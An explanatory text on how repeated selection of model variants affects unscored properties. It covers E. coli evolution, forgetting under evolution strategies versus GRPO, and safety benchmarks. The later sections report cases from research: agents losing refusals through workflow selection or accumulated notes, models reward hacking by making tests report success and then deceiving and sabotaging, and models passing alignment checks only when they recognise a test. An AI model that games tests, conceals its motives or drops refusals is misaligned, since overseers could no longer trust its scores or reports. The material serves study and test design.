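When an unscored property falls over many rounds, the remedy depends on the cause. In a trade-off, the changes that raise the score also lower the property, so a team has to change the score, for example by adding the property to a selection index. The loss may instead come from changes that don't help the score but build up because nothing removes them. In that case, the team can keep the same score and make fewer changes or filter them better.

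Biologists call these two causes antagonistic pleiotropy and mutation accumulation. Accumulation is drift with a downward bias, unlike the drift in the twenty-round illustration, which had no direction. The bias arises because a random change to something that works well is more likely to harm it than to improve it. Unselected changes can therefore lower a property on average even if that property is uncorrelated with the score.

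### Four tests

| Question | If the cause is a trade-off | If the cause is accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss continue after the score levels off? | It should slow down with the score | It should continue |
| Do replicate lineages lose the same things? | Mostly | Often not |
| Do larger populations lose less? | Not if they gain as much | Usually |
| Does the loss track the gain? | Lineages that gain more should lose more | The loss should depend on how much unselected change has occurred |

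None of these tests is conclusive alone. Replicates can lose the same ability without a trade-off if that ability is fragile. For example, if random changes damage long calculations more often than spelling, every lineage will get worse at long calculations. Timing can mislead too, because a late change that barely raises the score may still have large side effects.

In a large population, selection can remove changes that slightly lower the score, along with any other harm they do, but it can't remove changes that don't affect the score. In theory, those changes build up as fast as they arise, whatever the population's size. Evolution strategies (ES) differ because they average the noise of many copies, which shrinks every random change.

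### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest test of this kind is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply for about 6.6 generations until they run out of glucose. Selection favours growth on glucose, so the ability to live on other foods is an unscored property.

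In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) measured how well the populations used different foods after 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 generations. He published the results with Lenski the same year. He tested 95 foods with a dye that responds to the cells' respiration, and 64 gave useful results. As a group, the populations had clearly got worse on nine foods by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000. The number was still 16 at generation 20,000, when adaptation to glucose had also slowed to about a tenth of its early speed.

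These losses were early and parallel, as expected from a trade-off. Three populations also provided a test of accumulation, because faults in their DNA repair had raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. If unselected mutations had caused the losses, these "mutators" should have lost far more than the rest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.199). Cooper concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

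In the clearest example, all twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Bacteria with only the mutation that caused this loss grew slightly better on glucose. But the mutation also occurred unusually often, so even this parallel loss was not due to selection alone.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test and again found broad declines. But the test also showed a decline on glucose, even though the bacteria had become about 70% fitter on glucose by generation 20,000, so it was evidently a poor measure of growth.

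They therefore measured growth rates directly, in the same liquid that Lenski's laboratory used but with a different food each time. The dye test had shown widespread losses on most of these foods. The table counts the cases in which a population grew faster or slower on a food than its ancestor did. Some counts come from subtracting one group from the total.

| Mutation rate | Generation 20,000: faster | Generation 20,000: slower | Generation 50,000: faster | Generation 50,000: slower |
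|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Raised | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |

At generation 20,000, gains outnumbered losses in both the mutators and the other populations. This supports the view that selection on one score also improves much else, though only for a while. By generation 50,000, the mutators were worse in about three quarters of these cases, while the other populations were still better more often than worse.

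These results favour accumulation on several of the tests. Losses increased from 99 to 167 long after progress on glucose had slowed. At generation 20,000, the populations showed little sign of losing the same foods, apart from a few such as ribose. The losses also tracked the mutation rate more closely than they tracked the gain on glucose, since Cooper had found the mutators no fitter on glucose than the others at generation 20,000.

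Leiby and Marx found a further clue when they lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins work better in cooler conditions. At generation 50,000, the mutators had completely lost the ability to grow on a food in 61 cases. Growth returned at the lower temperature in 35 of them, compared with only 6 of 23 such cases in the other populations.

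Leiby and Marx do not rule out trade-offs. Different populations may have adapted to glucose through different mutations, each with its own side effects, so trade-offs could produce losses that differ between populations. To find out, researchers would have to put the mutations into the ancestor one at a time.

Some losses seem to be trade-offs. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) found that the same bacteria grew more slowly at extreme temperatures than their ancestors did, and that the mutators were no worse than the rest. This study measured growth, so the objection to the dye test doesn't apply. Cooper (2014), commenting on the newer results in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted that both causes were at work but still thought trade-offs best explained the early losses.

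Lenski's experiment can't show the effect of population size, because all twelve populations cycle through the same range, from about 5 million to 500 million cells. Cooper contrasts it with an experiment by Funchain and colleagues, who repeatedly cut populations of mutator *E. coli* down to very few cells. Those bacteria became less fit, and their losses were scattered across many functions. A lineage of models with a single parent per round is more like Funchain's bacteria than Lenski's, so we should expect it to accumulate unselected changes faster.

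### Forgetting under evolution strategies

Researchers have recently made similar comparisons in language models between ES and the gradient method GRPO, two methods that can reach similar scores. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 examples of Countdown, a number puzzle. They tested the checkpoints on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

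Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable, and Countdown accuracy peaked at 56.4%, compared with 53.0% under ES. If getting better at Countdown required losing HellaSwag accuracy, GRPO should have caused a loss too. The loss therefore looks like a side effect of ES rather than a necessary result of learning Countdown. However, Abdi and colleagues tracked forgetting in only one model and on only one benchmark.

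In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in a row: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a text. Each task used 200 examples and 100 ES iterations. After each one, they tested general knowledge with MMLU and instruction following with IFEval. The last column shows the distance between the ES model's weights and the original weights.

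| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO | Distance, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 87.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 122.8 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 150.0 |
| Reading | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 | 173.0 |

Over the four tasks, MMLU scores fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. So ES doesn't damage everything, and a team that tracked only instruction following would have preferred it. Hoy and colleagues don't report a range across seeds for these benchmark results, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

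The results for the training tasks do cover three seeds. Under ES, Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% just after the model trained on that task, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds. After training on the other three tasks, the average was 64.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Some seeds must have forgotten much more than others, which fits accumulation better than a fixed trade-off. Under GRPO, the average rose slightly over the same period, from 69.2% to 70.5%. A Llama model with 3 billion weights showed the same contrast with a single seed. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

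The model forgot much more of what it had learned on earlier tasks when Hoy and colleagues trained it for 300 iterations on each of the four tasks instead of 100. With ES on Countdown alone, the first 100 iterations raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and another 200 raised it only to 78.6%. For Countdown, then, forgetting evidently depended more on the number of iterations than on the gain in accuracy. The extra iterations helped more in chemistry, where they raised accuracy from 68.1% to 76.5%.

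### The random walk

The ES update includes noise that has nothing to do with the score, and Hoy and colleagues calculate how far this noise carries the weights. Take a weight that has no effect on the score. Its change in one iteration is

$$\Delta\theta_j = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_{nj}$$

where, as before, α is the step size, N the number of copies, Z a copy's rescaled score and ε its noise. For this weight, the scores and the noise are unrelated. Each ε has a variance of 1, and the squares of the N rescaled scores add up to N. The variance of the change is therefore (α²/N²) × N, or α²/N.

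If a model has d such weights, the squared length of one update is α²d/N on average. Because each iteration draws new noise, the updates point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add up. After T iterations,

$$E\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

The left side is the average squared distance from the starting weights, where the squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in each weight. The distance itself grows with the square root of T, as in a random walk.

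In the Qwen experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 iterations and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was a random walk. The GRPO model had moved only 1.84 by the end.

The ES model learned even though almost none of its movement improved its score. According to the theory, less than a hundred-millionth of the squared length of each update lies in the direction that raises the score fastest. But the useful parts point in similar directions from one iteration to the next, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of iterations, T, while the random parts largely cancel out.

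### Why a long walk may do little harm

A large distance in weight space need not mean a large change in behaviour, because the distance is spread over billions of weights. A typical weight moves by α√(T/N), which is about 0.0027 after 400 iterations. In these runs, ES added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight to each copy, and it can learn only if copies with that much noise still do the task reasonably well.

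The average effect of the walk on an unscored property, y, is approximately

$$E[\Delta y] \approx \frac{\alpha^2 T}{2N}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

This is the earlier formula for the average score of noisy copies, with the variance of the walk replacing the variance of the noise. As with the score, the loss is greatest at a sharp peak. Weights that don't affect y add nothing to the loss, however far they move.

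If the walk is the main cause of forgetting, the expected loss should grow in proportion to the number of iterations. On MMLU, the total loss after each task was 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points. A steady loss with the same final total would have been 0.9, 1.9, 2.8 and 3.7 points, which is fairly close.

Moving the original model's weights along the ES direction lowered MMLU and IFEval scores in much the same way as moving them along random directions. Moving them the same distance along the GRPO direction lowered the scores more. GRPO's advantage in these runs therefore came from moving the weights a much shorter distance, not from moving them in a direction that is harmless to other abilities.

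Model size probably also matters, since random noise did much less harm to the larger Qwen models in Gan and Isola's experiments. Abdi et al. and Hoy et al. trained models with 1 to 4 billion weights, so their results may overstate how much a far larger model would forget.

### Larger populations, smaller steps and anchors

The formula also shows how to reduce the walk. Using 120 copies instead of 30 cuts its squared length to a quarter but requires four times as much computation per iteration. Halving the step size and doubling the number of iterations halves the squared length without reducing the expected progress, as long as the direction of improvement stays about the same. Doubling the number of copies instead has the same effect and requires the same amount of computation.

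Researchers studying population size have mostly asked how few copies ES needs to learn a task. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) found that even two copies can be enough for a capable model, and that failures with two copies may come from how ES rescales the scores. For example, if both copies answer the same number of questions correctly, both rescaled scores are zero and the model doesn't change. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that larger models need fewer copies.

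A population just large enough to learn the task may be too small to protect the properties that the score does not measure. With two copies instead of 30, the squared length of the random walk would be 15 times as large for the same step size and number of iterations.

A developer could also anchor the weights by pulling them slightly back towards their starting values in each iteration. If each pull removes 1% of the distance, the squared length of the random walk levels off at about the value that an unanchored walk reaches after 50 iterations. Progress in a constant useful direction levels off at about 100 iterations' worth. In this simple case, a long anchored run would make as much useful progress as an unanchored run of 100 iterations and have about half its squared random movement, but it would take several times as many iterations.

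### Overfitting as another explanation

Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes caused the forgetting in earlier studies. In their experiments, ES changed the weights a lot, but the models largely kept their other abilities when trained with suitable settings. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and both studies that reported forgetting used only 200 examples per task.

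Overfitting would also explain why HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy levelled off. A model can keep adapting to its 200 training examples after it stops improving on new ones. The forgetting would then be a side effect of selection on the training score.

A team could separate the two explanations by running ES as usual but shuffling the scores among the copies in each iteration. The weights would move about as far as before, but the model would have nothing to overfit. Any average loss in this control run would have to come from the random walk.

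Ba and colleagues also report that the gains from ES come from the small share of weights that changed most. If this holds generally, a developer could reset the other weights to their original values after training. This would remove part of the random walk and keep the improvement.

Their study also found that GRPO does more damage than ES to the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on school arithmetic, GRPO lowered this share below the original model's at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES raised it on average. GRPO had the larger average gain when the model had only one attempt.

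This loss looks more like a trade-off. It occurred in most comparisons and has a plausible direct cause. GRPO raises the probability of answers that already succeed, which improves accuracy on a single attempt but leaves less variety for later attempts.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

GRPO is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it has just written, unlike in supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings. GRPO improved accuracy on the new task with almost no loss on six older benchmarks. When supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, the model lost much more on those benchmarks.

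The KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task, the same measure used in the best-of-n curve, was the best predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small image network that could already recognise digits and clothing. They trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

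On-policy training keeps KL low because it mostly changes how often the model gives answers it would already give. Suppose a model answers a question in one correct way 60% of the time, in another correct way 20% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two correct ways, their shares become 75% and 25%, and the KL of the new answers from the old ones is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the model instead learns to match a supervised data set that always uses the less common correct way, the KL is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Accuracy is perfect in both cases.

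Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy training with right-or-wrong rewards finds the fully correct model with the lowest KL. The proof uses KL from the new model to the old one, as in this example, but their best predictor of forgetting uses the opposite direction. In the image network, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on right and wrong answers from outside sources caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Where the answers came from therefore mattered more than whether they included wrong ones. In the image network, supervised training even caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when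 the researchers chose the labels to minimise KL.

Results from Shenfeld and colleagues weaken the idea that GRPO helps prevent forgetting by leaving most weights alone. Abdi and colleagues had suggested this after finding that about 95% of weights barely changed under GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models, but traced it to a number format that rounds very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and performance was the same.

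The link between KL and forgetting may be weaker in general than these experiments suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

KL on the new task may be especially misleading for ES. After Hoy and colleagues trained their Qwen model on Countdown, KL on Countdown was lower for ES than for GRPO (0.21 against 0.38), but KL on chemistry questions, which neither method had yet trained on, was higher (0.13 against 0.04). The gap on chemistry widened after the mathematics training. GRPO mainly changes the model's behaviour on the task it trains, whereas ES's random walk affects every task. A developer who uses ES should therefore also measure KL on questions unrelated to the training.

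## What happens to safety-related behaviour?

Most of the tests described so far measure skills. Safety-related behaviour may respond to selection differently, because a more capable model is better at both recognising a harmful request and carrying it out.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined which safety benchmarks simply follow general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, and used each model's score on the first component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its general capability. They then calculated the rank correlation between general capability and each safety benchmark, with safety scores signed so that higher means safer.

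| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by an AI judge | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
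| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA follow capability as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of what a model tends to do may not. They advise against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

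If the same correlations held among sibling variants, selecting on mathematics would improve a model's moral knowledge and make it more sycophantic. With ten variants and a score reliability of one half, a correlation of −0.67 would lower resistance to sycophancy by about 0.73 standard deviations per round. But the correlations may not hold among siblings, which are all the same size, because the 26 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B.

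The choice of measure can also create a correlation. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The correlation was 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. But on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A team that checked calibration with the Brier score would see an improvement whenever accuracy rose.

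Newer tests of agents show weaker links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents use dangerous tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe models. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated, and was much safer than most of the models rated above it.

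*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, avoiding this behaviour correlated at −0.44 with a combined score on two knowledge tests. When the researchers extended the set to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, about one standard error from zero. Within single organisations, it was near zero on average. This within-organisation result is closer to comparing siblings than the other results are, and it favours the view that such behaviour is left to chance, although one company's models still differ in size and training.

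In the same study, an apparent trade-off between two safety scores disappeared when the team tested more models. Among the first seven models, those that best recognised harmless agent behaviour also tended to carry out more harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two scores. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a team that tested only seven variants could easily see a trade-off that didn't exist.

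### Several kinds of safety

It may not make sense to ask whether selection makes a model safer overall. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%.

One of these factors is how strictly a model refuses. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Strictness had almost no correlation (0.01) with a second factor, which includes TruthfulQA. A team could therefore make its models refuse more without making them more truthful.

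*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability mostly rank models in the same order, but those meant to measure the same safety concept often don't. A concept like safety may have several separate parts, so the paper does not treat this disagreement as a sign of bad tests.

A selection index with one safety test may therefore leave most safety-related behaviour unscored. It could also reward the wrong thing. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

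$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Repeated selection on F1 could therefore favour variants that label every record unsafe.

Selection on one safety test may still protect closely related behaviour. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between refusing harmful tasks as an agent and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The estimate, from 19 models, is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

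### Safety losses in self-improving agents

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement. In one case, a program called AFlow revised an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which the agent calls a language model. The first workflow had one step that wrote an answer. AFlow revised it over 20 iterations on a set of programming problems, and the researchers kept the workflow that scored best. The language model did not change.

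When given 160 requests for malicious code, the agent refused 36.3% of them with the original workflow and 5.6% with the selected one. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The selected workflow wrote three answers independently, and a final step picked from them. Although this looked harmless, Shao and colleagues found that the final step could favour the more detailed answer, which may also be the more harmful one when the request is for malware. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always preferred code to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, which would happen 4.8% of the time. The measured rate of 5.6% is close to this, but the match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are usually more alike than the calculation assumes.

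If this explanation is right, the same step that helped the agent find working code also discarded its refusals. An instruction to consider safety when picking an answer raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. The comparison covers only the first and last workflows, so it doesn't show whether higher-scoring workflows generally refused less.

The other cases did not involve selection among agents. A coding agent called SE-Agent worked on 50 software repairs over three rounds and wrote notes on strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had notes, and 54.4% with the notes in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

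Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds lead to high ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. Shao and colleagues also found a gradual loss of safety over 200 steps in models trained on self-generated tasks, but that loss came from gradient training rather than memory.

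A single agent that collects notes has no rivals, so the Price equation for it has no selection term and all of the change is transmission change. These results therefore show what could happen between rounds of selection if agents passed their notes to their offspring. The loss would occur whichever agent the developer kept.

### Notes from harmless tasks

Notes that contain nothing harmful can still make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven language models collect notes only from harmless tasks, such as navigating a website. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents did not compete with one another. The researchers then tested the agents on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for an agent with a web browser. The share of these tasks that the agents completed rose for all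 seven models, by between 6 and 14 percentage points.

A longer prompt alone can make a model behave worse, so the team ran a control that removed the notes and expanded the instructions to keep the prompt the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that succeeded in this experiment, where agents added notes as they worked.

| Model | Before | With notes | Longer prompt without notes |
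|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt had little effect, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the rise. The agents became less safe early on, and none returned to its original level of safety. In one run of more than 800 steps, the rate of unsafe behaviour on a different benchmark rose slightly, from about 52% to just over 55%, and showed no sign of falling back.

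Annotators read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one to find the cause. In most of them, the notes had taught the agent how to carry out steps, and it applied those steps where it should have refused. In other cases, the notes had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task that it had previously failed for technical reasons. These cases, which reflect greater ability rather than less caution, made up between 18% and 39% of those in household tasks, depending on the model. Retrieving more notes at a time also made the agents less safe.

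Zhao and colleagues also let agents keep notes on harmful tasks. Notes about refusing kept the rate of unsafe behaviour down but made agents fail more of the harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. A developer who selected agents on harmless tasks alone would probably discard those notes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Shao and colleagues distinguish their cases from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, after fine-tuning language models to write insecure code and not tell the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

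Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025, using programming tasks from its own production training. Its model learned to reward hack, that is, to earn the reward without doing the task properly, for example by making a test program report success. It then became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other situations. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations but not in all of its work as an agent. When Anthropic stated in the training prompt that such hacks were acceptable, the model still learned to hack but mostly did not develop the other bad behaviour.

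In both studies, gradient training pushed the model directly towards the bad behaviour. Selection can only act on variants that already exist, but it may still pick out rare ones quickly. If 5% of variants learn to hack and a variant that hacks is always selected, a pool of ten contains at least one about 40% of the time. Within five rounds, 92% of lineages would have selected one.

Any other traits correlated with hacking would then spread through the lineage too. The training results show that hacking and dishonesty can be linked inside a model, and that the link depends on how the model learned to hack, but we can't infer from them how the two correlate among siblings. A prompt that permits hacking might weaken this correlation if the developer used it in the fine-tuning that produces the variants, but selection would still favour hackers.

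### Selection on alignment tests

Developers can add safety tests to the score, but these tests measure only what a model does, not why. A model may pass an honesty test because it is generally honest or because it recognises that it is being tested.

The behavioural selection model treats an AI model's behaviour as the result of many internal patterns, each of which influences what the AI model does in some situations. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces leads a training algorithm or a developer to keep that pattern. To predict which patterns an AI model will end up with, we need to know how well each one does under selection and how likely it was to arise.

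Very different motives can produce an equally high score. One model might aim for the reward itself, while another has a long-term goal of its own and scores well because that keeps it in use. A third might have no general aim, only habits that suit its training tasks. Selection on the score can't separate these models, although they could behave very differently after release. A model with the motive developers want may even score lower than these if the scoring contains mistakes. For example, an honest model would lose points on a faulty programming test that only a hack can pass.

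Extra checks before release are better at catching models with some motives than with others. For example, a developer could offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward would accept, and the developer could discard it, but a model that wants to be released would refuse if it realised that accepting would count against it.

Even a small advantage on such checks can add up. Suppose 10% of variants behave well only when they recognise a test, and they pass 95% of checks. The rest are well-intentioned but make mistakes, and they pass 80%. If the developer keeps every variant that passes and offspring are always the same type as their parent, the test-recognisers make up about 21% of the population after five rounds.

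This reasoning has limits because developers don't select hard enough to find the highest-scoring behaviour in every situation, and current models still get much of their behaviour from pretraining. Some models never find a hack that would have raised their reward. If each stage of training depends heavily on the habits left by earlier stages, knowing which motives score best may not help us much in predicting which ones a model will have.

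### Eicher's simulation

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models under selection on an alignment test. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the test result and another for its value, meaning how good its effects in the world are. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test result but has negative value, so the term doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

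The probability that model i becomes a parent is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}}$$

F is a model's test score and β is the strength of selection. When β is 0, all models have the same chance of becoming a parent. When β is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to become one.

In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their parents. Eicher varied the correlation between the test result and value, and ran each setting 50 times. As the correlation rose from 0 to 1, the average final value rose from −0.03 to 0.40, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero. The final test result was about the same at every correlation, so it did not show how good the models were.

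With no correlation between value and the test result, deceptive beliefs made up 25% of the total before selection. Selection increased their share, even though average value hardly changed, because it favours beliefs that raise the test result. When value is unrelated to the test, half of those beliefs have negative value, which makes them deceptive by definition.

The strength of selection hardly mattered. The average final value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 across all values of β, probably because copying creates no new variation. Stronger selection makes one model's descendants take over sooner, but after that there are no differences left to select between. Strength would probably matter more if a developer trained new variants every round.

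Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups: good, neutral and deceptive. The good and deceptive groups had the same average effect on the test, so the test did not distinguish between them. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, 32% of all beliefs were deceptive at the end. The final figure also includes beliefs from the other groups that happened to raise the test result and have negative value, so the deceptive group's own share may not have tripled.

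When offspring could also acquire new beliefs at random, selection had more variation to act on. At the strongest setting, the final test result was 0.96, compared with 0.70 without these mutations. But average value fell slightly as selection got stronger, from −0.06 to −0.08.

The last set of simulations changed the test over time. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and average value fell by 0.06. Gradually raising the correlation between the test and value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered the test result. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, raising value by 0.12 and cutting the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 points. According to the paper's conclusion, the test result also improved, but the paper's figures show no clear change.

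The results depend on choices Eicher made. The simulated beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and Eicher set the correlation between the test and real value. The simulation therefore shows what follows from a given correlation, but we can't use it to find the correlation for any existing test. Eicher also compared each change only with the baseline, so we don't know whether the combination needed all three parts.

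### An experiment with withheld safety tests

A developer could measure the effect of selection on safety by adding safety tests to the twenty-round experiment described earlier, with ten selected and ten control lineages. One team would select variants by their mathematics scores. A separate team would run the safety tests on every variant and keep the results sealed until the end. If the first team saw the results, it might avoid the worst variants, and safety would then influence selection.

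The control lineages resemble the unselected lines that animal breeders keep for comparison. If they also became less safe, training would be at least partly responsible. A larger loss of safety in the selected lineages would suggest that selection contributed, although chance differences between lineages could hide its effect.

The sealed tests should cover several kinds of safety, since a model that does well on one kind may do badly on another. Refusal tests should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything. Some tests should look like ordinary work, in case a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer should also check whether winning variants reached their scores by hacking.

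Comparing only the final models would be a weak test. If a safety property drifts by one standard deviation per round, the difference in means between ten selected and ten control lineages has a standard error of about 2 standard deviations after twenty rounds. With a score reliability of one half, this comparison would usually detect an effect of selection only if the property's correlation with real mathematical ability were stronger than about 0.25 in either direction. Analysing the 2,000 variants in the selected lineages would be much more precise. After subtracting each round's average, the team could estimate the correlation between the measured score and each safety property with a standard error of about 0.024.

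A third set of lineages could be selected on mathematics and one of the safety tests, while the other safety tests stayed sealed. If the sealed results also improved, selecting on the chosen test would protect more than the behaviour it measures. If only the score on the chosen test improved, the lineages would have learned to pass that test without becoming safer in other ways.

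## How well population genetics predicts model populations

Much of the reasoning so far treats rounds of model selection like generations of animals. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variation changes over generations, provides numerical predictions, so researchers can test this comparison on real models. Most of the tests use models trained on the output of earlier models. This inheritance differs from copying the selected model's weights, but rare properties can disappear by chance in both.

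### The Wright–Fisher model

The Wright–Fisher model describes a population in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. No variant has an advantage, so all change is random drift. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Giorgio Gilestro applies it to models that learn from their parents' output. He represents a model's knowledge as a probability distribution over separate items, such as facts, skills or kinds of behaviour. A child model learns from n samples of its parent's output, and the probability it assigns to each item equals that item's share of the samples.

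Diversity, H, is the probability that two random draws from a model are different items. With a probability of 1/n, two draws from the child trace back to the same training sample and must be identical. Otherwise they come from two separate draws from the parent, which differ with the parent's probability H. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds

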